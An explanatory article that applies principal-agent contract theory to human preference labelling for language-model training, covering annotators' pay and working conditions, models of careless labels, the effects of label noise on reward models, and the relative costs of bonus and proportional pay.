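# Principal-agent models of annotators and data companies in preference labelling

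## Who buys preference labels, and what the buyer cannot see

A preference label is a person's statement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these labels to teach a model which answers people like. Most annotators are paid, often through an intermediary firm, and neither the firm nor the AI developer can see how carefully they read. The standard economic tool for such situations is the principal-agent model, in which a principal offers a contract to an agent, who accepts it and then does something that matters to the principal but that the principal cannot observe. Applied to labelling, this economic model predicts how much care annotators will take under a given scheme of checks and pay.

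### From a label to a trained model

An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but AI developers ("labs" from here on) have commonly discarded the strength before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The choice shows only that the annotator preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. Labs ask for comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

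Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe two ways of using the labels. In the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the lab first fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to labels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The chance that an annotator picks y₁ depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₁ leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. To fit the reward model, the lab adjusts the scores to make the labels it bought as probable as possible under the formula. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same pairs, raising the probability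 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Neither method accounts for an annotator who did not read the answers. Liu and colleagues note that mainstream training relies on the usually unstated assumption that every label is an honest sample of the population's preferences.

### The chain from lab to annotator

Data companies recruit and manage annotators and sell the resulting labels to labs. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, traced at least 30 intermediaries that do data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of them apparently for Amazon. The count relies on public information, so the true number is probably higher. Some of these firms, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing companies that employ or contract workers. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run platforms where large pools of online workers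 take on individual projects or tasks. There can also be more than one company between the annotator and the lab. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that some workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google products, have a contract with one of at least seven staffing firms below it.

Labs buy labels in bursts, and they want labels on answers from their current family of models. Comparisons of another model's answers work less well for training, so old labels lose value. In Lambert's description, a typical contract runs about six weeks with weekly deliveries, a small one costs around $500,000, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches. The public doesn't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other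 AI systems.

Some workers are still paid to compare two answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who did this for the platform Outlier. But much of the money has moved to more elaborate work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on Mercor, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, she and several hundred others wrote prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal, and each task took several hours. On her next, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. The models in the literature cover simple pairwise labels, and it is an open question how far they apply to grading rubrics that take hours to write.

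Hourly pay varies widely. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS that draws partly on Mercor's own compilation of wage data, gives an average of $31 for AI trainers, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed experts in medicine, law and finance. It also cites workers who reported pay near €3. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median of $15 among the 160 workers they surveyed in 2025. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted discontented workers, but their median is within the Dagens PS range for simple tasks.

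Advertised hourly rates are a poor guide to income, because few people get full-time hours at them. Mercor advertises an average above $95 an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day. If both figures hold, the average contractor earns roughly $930 a week for about ten hours of work. The research firm Sacra estimates that 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to contractors.

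Workers get little notice of new work. Katya received her second offer on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call scheduled for 45 minutes after she was to sign. The managers on her first project called the lab only "the client". She also had to install monitoring software. Many workers have a time allowance for each task, and more than half of those with one told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that it was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said the client cut the allowance and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of people competing for tasks tripled. Disputes over unpaid work and cancelled projects are common.

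### The model in symbols

Liu and colleagues make the AI company the principal and the annotator the agent. In practice a data company often sets the terms, so "buyer" will mean whoever sets the annotator's pay and decides how the labels are checked. The buyer offers a contract, which the annotator accepts or refuses. An annotator who accepts then chooses how much care to take. The buyer checks some of the labels, which gives a noisy signal of that care, and pays the amount the contract sets for that signal.

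Write η for the annotator's commitment rate, the share of items judged with care, and w for the payment. The two sides' utilities are

annotator: Uₐ = G(w) − E(η)

buyer: Uₚ = μ(η) − w

G is the value of money to the annotator, E is the annotator's disutility of effort, and μ is the value of the labels to the buyer. Both E and μ rise with the annotator's care, η, but E typically rises at an increasing rate, while μ has diminishing returns.

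A workable contract has to meet two conditions. Let 𝔼 stand for the average over the luck of the check. The participation constraint is

𝔼[G(w)] − E(η) ≥ U₀

where U₀ is what the annotator gets by refusing: leisure, or another platform. The incentive constraint requires that the η on which the buyer counts be the one that maximises 𝔼[G(w)] − E(η) for the annotator. Asking for more care in the instructions does nothing in this model unless the pay rule also makes more care worthwhile.

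If the buyer could see η and write it into the contract, only the participation constraint would matter. In this first-best case, the buyer would specify the best η and pay a fixed wage just high enough to make the job worth taking. When η is hidden, the buyer controls only the pay rule, and the second-best is the best result that satisfies both the participation and incentive constraints. The gap between the first-best and second-best is the buyer's loss from not observing η.

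*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) has a numerical example that isn't about labelling but can be adapted to show the gap between an annotator's effort and what the buyer observes. Suppose an annotator can click idly, skim, or read carefully, and the buyer observes only whether the batch turns out worthless (value 0), passable (1) or good (7). Idle clicking always gives a worthless batch. Skimming gives a passable or a good one with equal probability, and careful reading gives a good one with probability 5/6 and otherwise a passable one.

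| Action | Cost to annotator | Expected value to buyer | Annotator's net gain: 1 for passable, 3 for good | Annotator's net gain: 3 for good only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click idly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skim | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Read carefully | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

If the buyer could see effort, it would pay 2 for careful reading and keep 4. When effort is hidden, a contract that also rewards passable batches leads the annotator to skim, and the buyer keeps 2. The best contract pays 3 for a good batch and nothing otherwise. The annotator is then indifferent between skimming and careful reading. By convention, an indifferent annotator does what the buyer prefers, so the buyer keeps 3.5. The 0.5 the buyer loses by not seeing effort goes to the annotator, because pay in this example cannot fall below zero and so the buyer cannot charge for bad batches.

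In Liu and colleagues' model, the loss comes from risk aversion instead. They assume that G flattens as pay rises, so an extra $50 means less to someone who already has $200 than to someone with nothing. If G(w) = √w, a guaranteed $100 is worth 10 to the annotator. A coin flip between nothing and $200 has the same average payout but is worth only about 7.1. To raise that to 10, the buyer would have to increase the prize to $400, doubling the average cost. Any contract that ties pay to a noisy check exposes the annotator to some risk of this kind, and the buyer has to pay extra to compensate.

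### Effort, skill and preference

A supervisor who rechecks 100 labels and disagrees with 30 cannot tell the cause from that count alone. The annotator may have clicked at random on 60 items and matched the supervisor on half of them by luck, read everything but misjudged 30 hard questions, or preferred short answers where the supervisor likes thorough ones. These causes call for very different remedies.

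Annotators choose how much effort to make, so pay can change it. Economists call the problem of hidden effort moral hazard. Skill is mostly fixed by the time an annotator sees the task, and a bonus can't quickly raise it, so the useful tools are selection and training. The industry relies heavily on selection. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, after a video interview run by an AI avatar. Training looks weaker, since 87% of the respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they regularly got tasks for which they had no adequate training.

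The lab set out to buy sincere preferences, and a contract that punishes them teaches annotators to guess what the supervisor likes. Liu and colleagues account for sincere preferences by letting careful annotators in their model disagree about the same pair. They treat skill more crudely. Although they mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of bad labels, their model represents quality as a single number, η, which the annotator chooses freely. When low quality comes from lack of expertise, the model will overstate what better incentives can do.

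Monitoring software can record that a window was open for four minutes, but it cannot show whether the annotator weighed the two answers.

### Why the usual remedies are weak

A buyer can check some preference labels against a right answer, for example by running code or comparing a solution to a mathematics problem with the correct result. But in these cases a lab can also generate the comparison automatically, so it has the least need of an annotator. No objective test exists for an advertising text or a piece of financial analysis, according to the report on Mercor. Many comparisons are also close. In three of the four public preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, most pairs had no clear winner, so careful labels will often look like random ones.

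The other familiar remedy is to pay by results, which here would mean the performance of the finished model. Labs do look at performance, and Lambert says they hope to see the model visibly improve by the fourth or fifth week of deliveries. But it is hard to attribute an improvement to one annotator, because a lab pools that annotator's labels with everyone else's, often adds AI-generated data, and then scores the model on dozens of measures.

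A single annotator has little effect on a large dataset. Suppose an annotator contributes 1,000 labels a week for six weeks to a set of one million. If they choose every label by coin flip, about 3,000 are wrong, which adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the share of wrong labels in the set. Liu and colleagues cite work that puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20% already. An evaluation of the finished model is unlikely to detect such a small change, let alone trace it to the annotator.

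### Flat pay without checks

Suppose the buyer pays a fixed amount w for the batch and does not inspect the labels. G(w) is then the same whatever the annotator does, so the only part of Uₐ that depends on η is −E(η). Because E(η) rises with effort, the annotator does best at η = 0 and labels at random. Raising w makes the job more attractive to accept but does not change the annotator's choice of η. In the numerical example, a flat payment of 2 gives the annotator a utility of 2 for idle clicking, 1 for skimming and 0 for careful reading.

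Payment per label strengthens the incentive to rush. The calculation above holds the number of labels fixed, but a real annotator can use the time saved to label more. At a hypothetical dollar per comparison, an annotator who spends four careful minutes on each item earns $15 an hour, while one who glances at each item for thirty seconds earns $120.

The prediction depends on effort being unpleasant from the start, which is not true of everyone. Katya liked the work and found the models interesting. For someone like her, E may fall at first and rise only later, and flat pay then buys only the care the annotator would have taken anyway. A buyer who cannot identify such people, and who expects η = 0, will pay at most μ(0), the value of a batch of random labels. At that price, an annotator who would gladly have read every answer for a decent wage cannot get paid for that care.

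## How effort enters a label, and what careful labels are worth

The commitment rate η affects the lab only through the labels, so the model needs a rule that maps η to a pattern of choices. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) offer two such rules in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The two rules are nearly the same for close comparisons but differ for easy ones, and the difference affects what a reward model learns.

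### Two models of a careless label

In the first model, the annotator judges an item with care with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers y₁. It may be well short of 1, because careful people disagree. Then

P(label y₁) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½)

With p = 0.7 and η = 0.6, the annotator picks y₁ 62% of the time.

Experiments on noisy data usually reverse a share ε of the labels rather than replace some with coin flips. A coin flip matches the careful answer half the time, so someone who flips a coin on 40% of items reverses 20% of the labels. The general conversion is ε = (1 − η)/2. A flip rate of 10% corresponds to η = 0.8, 30% to η = 0.4, and 50% to η = 0, or no care at all.

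In the second model, effort is an inverse temperature, a number that sets how sharply choices follow the scores. It multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(label y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bradley-Terry, and at η = 0 it is a coin flip. A p of 0.7 corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. Multiplying that by 0.6 gives 0.51, and the formula again gives 62%. On clearer pairs the two models come apart:

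| Careful annotators who prefer y₁ | Coin-flip model, η = 0.6 | Temperature model, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 74% | 79% |
| 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 99% | 79% | 94% |

The coin-flipper gets at least 20% of pairs wrong, however obvious they are, because a coin flip doesn't depend on the answers. The temperature model is closer to an annotator who skims every pair, missing subtle differences but catching obvious ones. Real annotators probably do some of both. Liu and colleagues base their analysis of checks and contracts on the coin-flip model.

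### What the reward model learns

Under the temperature model, the labels still follow Bradley-Terry, but with every score difference multiplied by η. A lab with enough data therefore recovers the right ranking of answers, with differences that are 40% too small if η = 0.6. This does little harm, because in reinforcement learning the lab maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and cutting the penalty's weight by 40% gives the same result as the true scores would have.

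Coin flips shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones, so rescaling cannot undo the distortion. At η = 0.6, a true difference of 0.85 looks like 0.49 in the labels, a true difference of 4.6 looks like 1.35, and no difference can look larger than 1.39. Suppose answer A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2. The labels then imply a gap of 0.99 for each step but only 1.32 between A and C. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the two steps, which is 1.97, so any scores the lab fits will misstate some of these comparisons.

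A lab that knew η could allow for the coin flips when fitting its model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that a single reliability weight gives the exact likelihood when the flip rate is known. They also point out that an older method, Crowd-BT, fits one such weight per annotator.

The correction removes the distortion but can't restore the missing information. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies a simplified model of preference training. It finds that when the examples are hard to separate in the language model's internal representation, the number of labels needed to keep errors low grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1/η² because η = 1 − 2ε. On that scaling, a lab needs about 2.8 times as many labels at η = 0.6 as at full care, and 11 times as many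 at η = 0.3.

Scores do shrink in practice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on a public preference dataset with a growing share of labels swapped. The average score margin halved at 16% swaps for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma-2-2B. For close pairs, both effort models predict halving at η = 0.5, or 25% swaps, which is between the two measurements. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also reported that accuracy was fairly robust to 30–40% flips, while the predicted probabilities drifted toward 50%. A buyer who judges a batch only by the accuracy of the resulting reward model could easily miss a drop in care.

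### The cost of care

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rising cost of care with a convex function, E(η) = 0.18η². Raising the level of care, η, from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.0018, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 costs 0.034, about 19 times as much.

They justify assuming convexity by appealing to human nature, saying that it takes more effort to improve work that is already good. A more concrete argument is that an annotator who decides which items to read carefully will start with short answers on familiar topics and leave the long technical ones until last, so each additional item takes more effort. But this argument conflicts with the coin-flip model, in which care is equally likely on every item.

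A convex cost also allows the annotator's best choice to lie between reading everything and reading nothing. If careful reading were equally burdensome on every item and expected pay rose linearly with η, both the burden and the pay would grow at constant rates, so the annotator would read either everything or nothing.

Real costs may not be convex near zero. An annotator may have to study a long set of guidelines before producing the first careful label. Small increases in the extra pay would have no effect until it covered that fixed cost, at which point care might jump.

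### The value of care

Liu and colleagues use a concave function for the buyer's side, μ(η) = ½η^0.8, with a money utility of G(w) = 1 − exp(−w) and an outside option worth nothing. With these functions, even a buyer who could observe effort perfectly would ask for η of about 0.94 rather than 1, because beyond that point the annotator wants more pay for extra care than the buyer gains from it. The functions are illustrative, but some carelessness is worth tolerating whenever the last bit of care would cost the buyer more than it adds.

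The contract papers draw their evidence of diminishing returns largely from Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Gao and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as the true ones, and corrupted these to a chosen noise rate before training. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

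Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Raising commitment η from 0 to 0.2 could therefore raise the win rate as much as raising it from 0.4 to 1. Training still helped at 45% noise (η = 0.1), but training on completely random labels made the model worse than before, so μ(0) may be negative. If so, a buyer who expects no care should refuse the labels even if they are free.

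Gao and colleagues also compared kinds of noise, including random flips and temperature noise, which are equivalent to the two effort models. At equal noise rates, the damage did not differ significantly. If this holds more widely, a buyer who knows the overall error rate needn't worry much about which effort model is right. However, their experiments contained no human labels, and the same reward model was used to produce the correct answers and to judge the results.

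Newer results mostly show the same shape, but differ on how sharply it bends. For reward models trained on graded preferences, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports RewardBench accuracy of 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 when a quarter of the labels are random and 0.532 when all are. The first three-quarters of care therefore added 27 points and the last quarter about 4. Im and Li found that the bend depends on the material. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express particular attitudes. When the model represented an attitude distinctly, accuracy held up until the noise was heavy. When it represented an attitude less distinctly, accuracy began a roughly linear decline much sooner, so extra care improved accuracy about as much at the top of the scale as in the middle.

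Luo and colleagues ran direct preference optimization on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 20,000 comparisons, and scored the result against the same training on clean labels:

| Labels flipped | Equivalent η | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, reliability-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 41.7% | 53.7% |
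| 30% | 0.4 | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The last column comes from their method, which gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model contradicts. An earlier method, from *PLC-DPO* (2026), did about as well in their tests. Taken at face value, these figures imply that μ is flat from η = 0.4 upward and that a lab with the right training method has no reason to pay for more care than that.

That conclusion seems premature. The method also beat ordinary training when no labels were flipped, so part of its advantage doesn't come from catching errors. It flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, and at least half of its flags were wrong. The flips were random, which is the easiest case, and a reward model judged the results. Still, the experiment shows that μ depends on how the lab trains as well as on the labels, so better training methods can lower what a buyer should be willing to pay for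 careful labelling.

These experiments all changed the noise in a whole dataset, but a contract concerns one annotator. An annotator who supplies 0.6% of the labels moves the average η so little that the curve is almost straight over that range. The value of that annotator's care depends on how careful the others are, and with diminishing returns it is highest when they are careless. The curvature matters to a buyer who sets one pay rule for everybody, because that rule shifts the whole average at once.

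### Three annotators with the same record

In this example, 80% of careful people prefer y₁ in a pair, and a supervisor would choose y₁ 90% of the time. Three annotators label many pairs like it. The first flips a coin on half of them. The second reads every pair but lacks the expertise to judge half of them, and guesses on those. The third reads and understands every pair, but belongs to a group that splits 65 to 35 on such pairs.

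| Annotator | Chooses y₁ | Agrees with supervisor | Agrees with supervisor after reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless on half | 65% | 62% | 74% |
| Lacks expertise on half | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Careful, from a different group | 65% | 62% | 62% |

Checking more pairs of this kind would not help. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that an annotator agrees with the supervisor is (1 + cη)/2, where η is the annotator's effort, the signal strength c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), and pₑ is the supervisor's chance of choosing y₁. The agreement rate depends only on the product cη, so an annotator who makes little effort but shares the supervisor's tastes can agree as often as one who makes full effort but has different tastes.

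Suppose the buyer now pays a dollar for every agreement on 100 checked items. All three annotators earn $62 on average. The first has the intended incentive to work harder, since reading everything would earn $12 more. The other two already read everything, so they work harder than the first for the same money. If they dislike effort as much as the first annotator and have the same outside options, they will reach their participation constraint first as the buyer lowers the rate, and the buyer would lose the two careful annotators while keeping the careless one.

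An annotator who reads the answers and always reports what the supervisor would probably choose earns $90. This is an increase of $28, more than twice the increase for careful, sincere judgement.

Some comparisons do distinguish the first annotator from the other two. When a pair is so clear that every careful reader with basic competence would give the same answer, the second and third annotators would label it correctly, while the first would still get it wrong a quarter of the time. This is the argument for golden questions, items with a clear, known answer that the buyer hides among ordinary ones to test the annotator.

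The same ambiguity affects published noise rates. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a reference such as an expert's choice, and cite rates of 19–37% for crowd workers. If all of that disagreement came from coin flips, commitment would lie between 0.26 and 0.62. Some of it is surely honest disagreement, so this range understates the workers' care by an unknown amount. Automated checks call for similar caution. In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs that the experimenters treated as clean.

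A perfect reference wouldn't settle individual cases either. Luo and colleagues calculate how reliably one can tell from a single label whether it is a genuine preference or a reversed one, assuming both are equally likely beforehand and the true preference probabilities are known. The best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time on a 70–30 pair and 5% of the time on a 95–5 pair. Pay based on a single close comparison therefore depends mostly on chance.

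### What the coin flip leaves out

An annotator who wants to save effort can choose the longer answer every time, which is as quick as flipping a coin and looks more respectable. Suppose an annotator reads 60% of items and picks the longer answer on the rest. On a pair where 70% of careful people prefer the shorter answer, this annotator picks it only 42% of the time, while a coin-flipper with the same η picks it 62% of the time. Coin flips weaken the evidence for the better answer, but the length rule reverses it, so a lab that buys more of these labels becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A fixed rule also gives the same answer when an item is repeated, so repeat checks don't catch it.

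Luo and colleagues simulated both cases, flipping labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, ordinary training was off by about 22 degrees under random flips and 34 degrees under feature-dependent ones. Their corrected method was off by 22 and 32 degrees, so it did little to reduce the bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on pure noise ordered answers by length, which suggests that a length bias can arise even when annotators don't share one.

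Fatigue violates the assumption that η is constant. An annotator might read 90% of items carefully in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, for an average of 0.6. Im and Li expect the average noise rate to govern the result when each label has its own chance of error, so the simple model may do reasonably well here. But if a label's value for training grows with η², as the sample-size result suggests, a lab that knew which labels came from the morning could extract about 25% more information than from a steady annotator at 0.6, a gain the simple model leaves out. The model also holds the number of items fixed, so it can't show whether shorter batches would make careful reading easier.

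Effort probably varies with difficulty too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the constant error rate with one that depends on the prompt and on the relation between the two answers. A pair can be difficult because careful people disagree about it or because the better answer takes work to identify. If careful people split 55 to 45, an annotator who guesses shifts the odds by only five points, which does the lab very little harm. (Some careful people may have no stable preference on such a pair.) Guessing does more harm when the pair is two long mathematical arguments, one with an error near the end. Careful readers would nearly all agree on the better one, but finding the error takes the most work, so an annotator who is saving effort has most reason to skip that pair. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports larger losses from random labels on reasoning and hard chat questions than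 on safety questions. If annotators save their effort on those items, the same average η will do the lab more harm than experiments with evenly spread noise suggest.

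## Bonus or proportional pay for a risk-averse annotator

Each item the buyer checks passes with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c is the signal strength of the check and η is the annotator's commitment rate. The buyer bases pay on X, the number of passes among n checked items. A bonus contract pays a base amount plus a fixed sum if X reaches a pass mark, while a proportional contract pays the same amount for every pass. Which contract is cheaper depends mostly on how finely annotators can adjust their effort.

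### The benchmark with visible care

If the buyer could see η, it would choose both the pay and the level of care:

maximise μ(η) − 𝔼[w] over w and η, subject to 𝔼[G(w)] − E(η) ≥ U₀

When η is hidden, the buyer chooses only a pay rule F, which assigns a payment to each possible count:

maximise μ(η) − 𝔼[F(X)] over F, subject to 𝔼[G(F(X))] − E(η) ≥ U₀, where η is the level that maximises 𝔼[G(F(X))] − E(η)

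In the first-best case, the buyer pays a fixed wage just high enough for the annotator to accept the job, w = G⁻¹(E(η) + U₀). The buyer then only has to choose η.

With the illustrative functions of Liu and colleagues (μ(η) = ½η^0.8, G(w) = 1 − e^(−w), E(η) = 0.18η² and U₀ = 0), the wage is −ln(1 − 0.18η²), and the buyer does best where an extra bit of care adds as much value as it adds to the wage:

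0.4η^(−0.2) = 0.36η / (1 − 0.18η²)

This holds at η ≈ 0.944. The wage is about 0.175, the labels are worth 0.477, and the buyer keeps 0.303. The functions have no currency, but to make later comparisons easier to read, we treat one unit as $1,000 and the job as one batch of labels. An annotator with this utility function is fairly cautious and would accept a certain $380 over an even chance of $1,000 or nothing.

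| Care, η | Value of the labels | Wage | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $287 | $46 | $241 |
| 0.8 | $418 | $122 | $296 |
| 0.944 | $477 | $175 | $303 |
| 1 | $500 | $198 | $302 |

The buyer's payoff is nearly flat around the best level of care. Missing that level by 0.14 costs the buyer only $7, so a contract that gets it roughly right is almost as good as one that gets it exactly right.

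### Why a risk-neutral annotator poses no problem

An annotator is risk-neutral if only average pay matters to them, so that G(w) = w. Suppose the buyer pays a base α plus β times the share of checked items passed. The annotator's expected utility is

α + β(1 + cη)/2 − E(η)

Raising η by a small amount raises expected pay by βc/2 times that amount and raises the effort cost by E′(η) times that amount. The annotator stops where the two are equal, so the buyer can get any chosen level η* by setting

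β = 2E′(η*)/c

Because E is convex, this is the annotator's only best choice. When the check is weak, extra care raises the pass rate only a little, so the slope must be steep. The buyer sets α so that the contract is just worth accepting. Average pay is then E(η*) + U₀, the same as if the buyer could see η.

Take the earlier example in which 80% of careful people prefer y₁ and the supervisor picks it 90% of the time, so that c = 0.48. To get η = 0.944, the slope has to be 1.416 and the base −0.868. The annotator hands over $868 at the start and earns back $14.16 for each percentage point of the pass rate. At the target level the pass rate averages 72.7%, and the annotator ends up with $160 on average, which just covers the effort. (With a risk-neutral annotator the buyer would actually want full care, since the last bit of it is worth 0.40 per unit and costs 0.36. Keeping the target at 0.944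 makes the cases comparable.)

This argument doesn't depend on how many items are checked, so checking one is enough. The annotator then gains $548 if the item passes and loses $868 if it fails.

Economists call this arrangement selling the project to the agent. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) uses it in a different hidden-effort problem, where the principal charges an upfront price equal to the whole first-best surplus and gives the agent all the revenue. The agent then weighs every cost and benefit of the project, and so chooses as the principal would have wanted. This only works if the agent can pay upfront and doesn't mind the risk. Few annotators can pay $868 for the right to label a batch, and one with the utility function above would reject the one-item contract even if careful reading took no effort.

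### What random pay costs the buyer

With G(w) = 1 − e^(−w), the annotator's pay must provide an average utility of 0.160 to cover the effort at the target. A guaranteed payment of $175 does this. Pay that depends partly on luck must be more than $175 on average, and the buyer loses the difference.

When the risk is modest, the extra cost of risky pay is proportional to the variance of pay. With this utility function, it is about half the variance when pay is measured in units of $1,000. Pay with a standard deviation of $100 therefore costs the buyer about 0.1²/2 = 0.005 units, or $5, more than certain pay.

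Comparing contracts then comes down to how much randomness each one needs in order to make η = 0.944 the annotator's best choice.

### Why the annotator settles just above the pass mark

Under a bonus contract, extra care on a checked item affects pay only if the other items leave the annotator exactly one pass short. If the pass mark is k, the rate at which the chance of a bonus rises with η is

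(c/2) × n × P(exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 items pass)

This is close to a bell curve when plotted against η. It peaks at the level of care whose expected pass rate is about k/n. An annotator well below that level will almost certainly miss the bonus, and one well above it will almost certainly get it, so neither has much reason to take more care. As n grows, the bell becomes narrower and taller, with its width proportional to 1/√n and its height proportional to √n.

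The annotator compares the marginal cost of effort with its marginal benefit, which is the bell curve multiplied by the value of the bonus. In the example, the marginal cost is 0.36η, a gently sloping straight line that crosses the scaled curve twice. The marginal cost is above the benefit to the left of the lower crossing and below it just to the right, so an annotator at the lower crossing would gain by moving either way. Utility is highest at the upper crossing, which lies on the falling side of the curve, above the pass mark.

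How far the annotator's expected pass rate settles above the mark depends on the size of the bonus. The annotator can always click at random and collect the base pay, so the bonus has to make up for the entire cost of careful work, however much of the work is checked. With a fixed bonus, the marginal incentive follows a bell curve whose peak grows with √n. The curve falls to the level of the marginal cost after roughly √(log n) widths, and each width is proportional to 1/√n. The expected pass rate therefore settles above the mark by a distance of order √(log n / n).

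That distance determines the chance of failing. At the annotator's chosen level, n times the chance of finishing one pass short has to stay roughly constant, so the chance of landing exactly on the mark is of order 1/n. Each lower count is slightly less likely than the one above it, by a fraction of order √(log n / n). Adding up this geometric series gives a total chance of failure of order

(1/n) × √(n / log n) = 1/√(n log n)

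The amount of pay at risk stays about the same, so the variance of pay and the buyer's resulting loss shrink no faster than the chance of failure.

A small bonus has the most effect when the buyer puts the mark at the result expected from the target level, where the bell curve peaks, but the annotator may then be better off clicking at random. With c = 0.48 and 100 checked items, a bonus worth about 0.158 in utility would make the marginal incentive match the marginal cost. The annotator would get it only half the time, for an average of 0.079, while the effort costs 0.160, so clicking at random would be better. The buyer has to raise the bonus and lower the mark until the annotator prefers careful work to both slightly less careful work and no effort at all.

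Liu and colleagues also prove that, when many items are checked, the variance is lowest if the buyer pays the bonus for every count above a threshold and for none below it. Their comparison includes schemes that pay the bonus for any other set of counts, or with a probability that depends on the count.

### Proportional pay and the limit for any contract

When each pass earns the same amount, extra care is worth about the same whatever the annotator's pass rate. Its value doesn't follow a bell curve, and care never stops mattering. As n grows, the slope the buyer needs stays close to a fixed level, while the variance in the pass rate due to luck falls as 1/n. The buyer's loss therefore also falls as 1/n.

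The calculation is short if the annotator's utility, rather than the pay itself, rises in a straight line with the pass rate, and with many checked items the two are nearly the same. The slope in utility has to be 2E′(η*)/c, as in the risk-neutral case. The variance of the pass rate is (1 − c²η*²)/4n. Multiplying this by the square of the slope gives

variance of utility = E′(η*)² / (I n), with I = c²/(1 − c²η*²)

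where I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one checked item reveals about η.

No other contract can improve on this rate. To motivate the annotator, average utility from pay has to rise with η at the rate E′(η*). The Cramér-Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, says how stable such a quantity can be: anything computed from n checked items whose average responds to η at that rate has a variance of at least E′(η*)²/(I n). Liu and colleagues use this argument to show that the loss is at least of order 1/(I n) for every pay rule, however complicated. Their results for the three cases are:

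| Contract | Order of the buyer's loss |
|---|---|
| Bonus | 1/√(I n log n) |
| Proportional | 1/(I n) |
| Any contract | at least 1/(I n) |

The same orders hold whether the buyer insists on the first-best level of care or lets the contract aim slightly elsewhere.

The lower bound concerns only how fast the loss falls, and the exact optimum may have another shape. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) derives optimal contracts made of several straight segments for a risk-averse agent, under a broad set of conditions. In one variant, pay is zero for poor results and rises in a straight line past some point. The "first-order approach" of the title means checking only that the agent wouldn't gain from a small change in effort. This shortcut needs justifying because, under the badly placed bonus above, the annotator has no reason to do slightly less but good reason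 to do nothing.

### The rates at 100 and 400 checked items

Leaving out the constants, and using natural logarithms, the two rates are:

| Checked items, n | Bonus: 1/√(n log n) | Proportional: 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.0025 |

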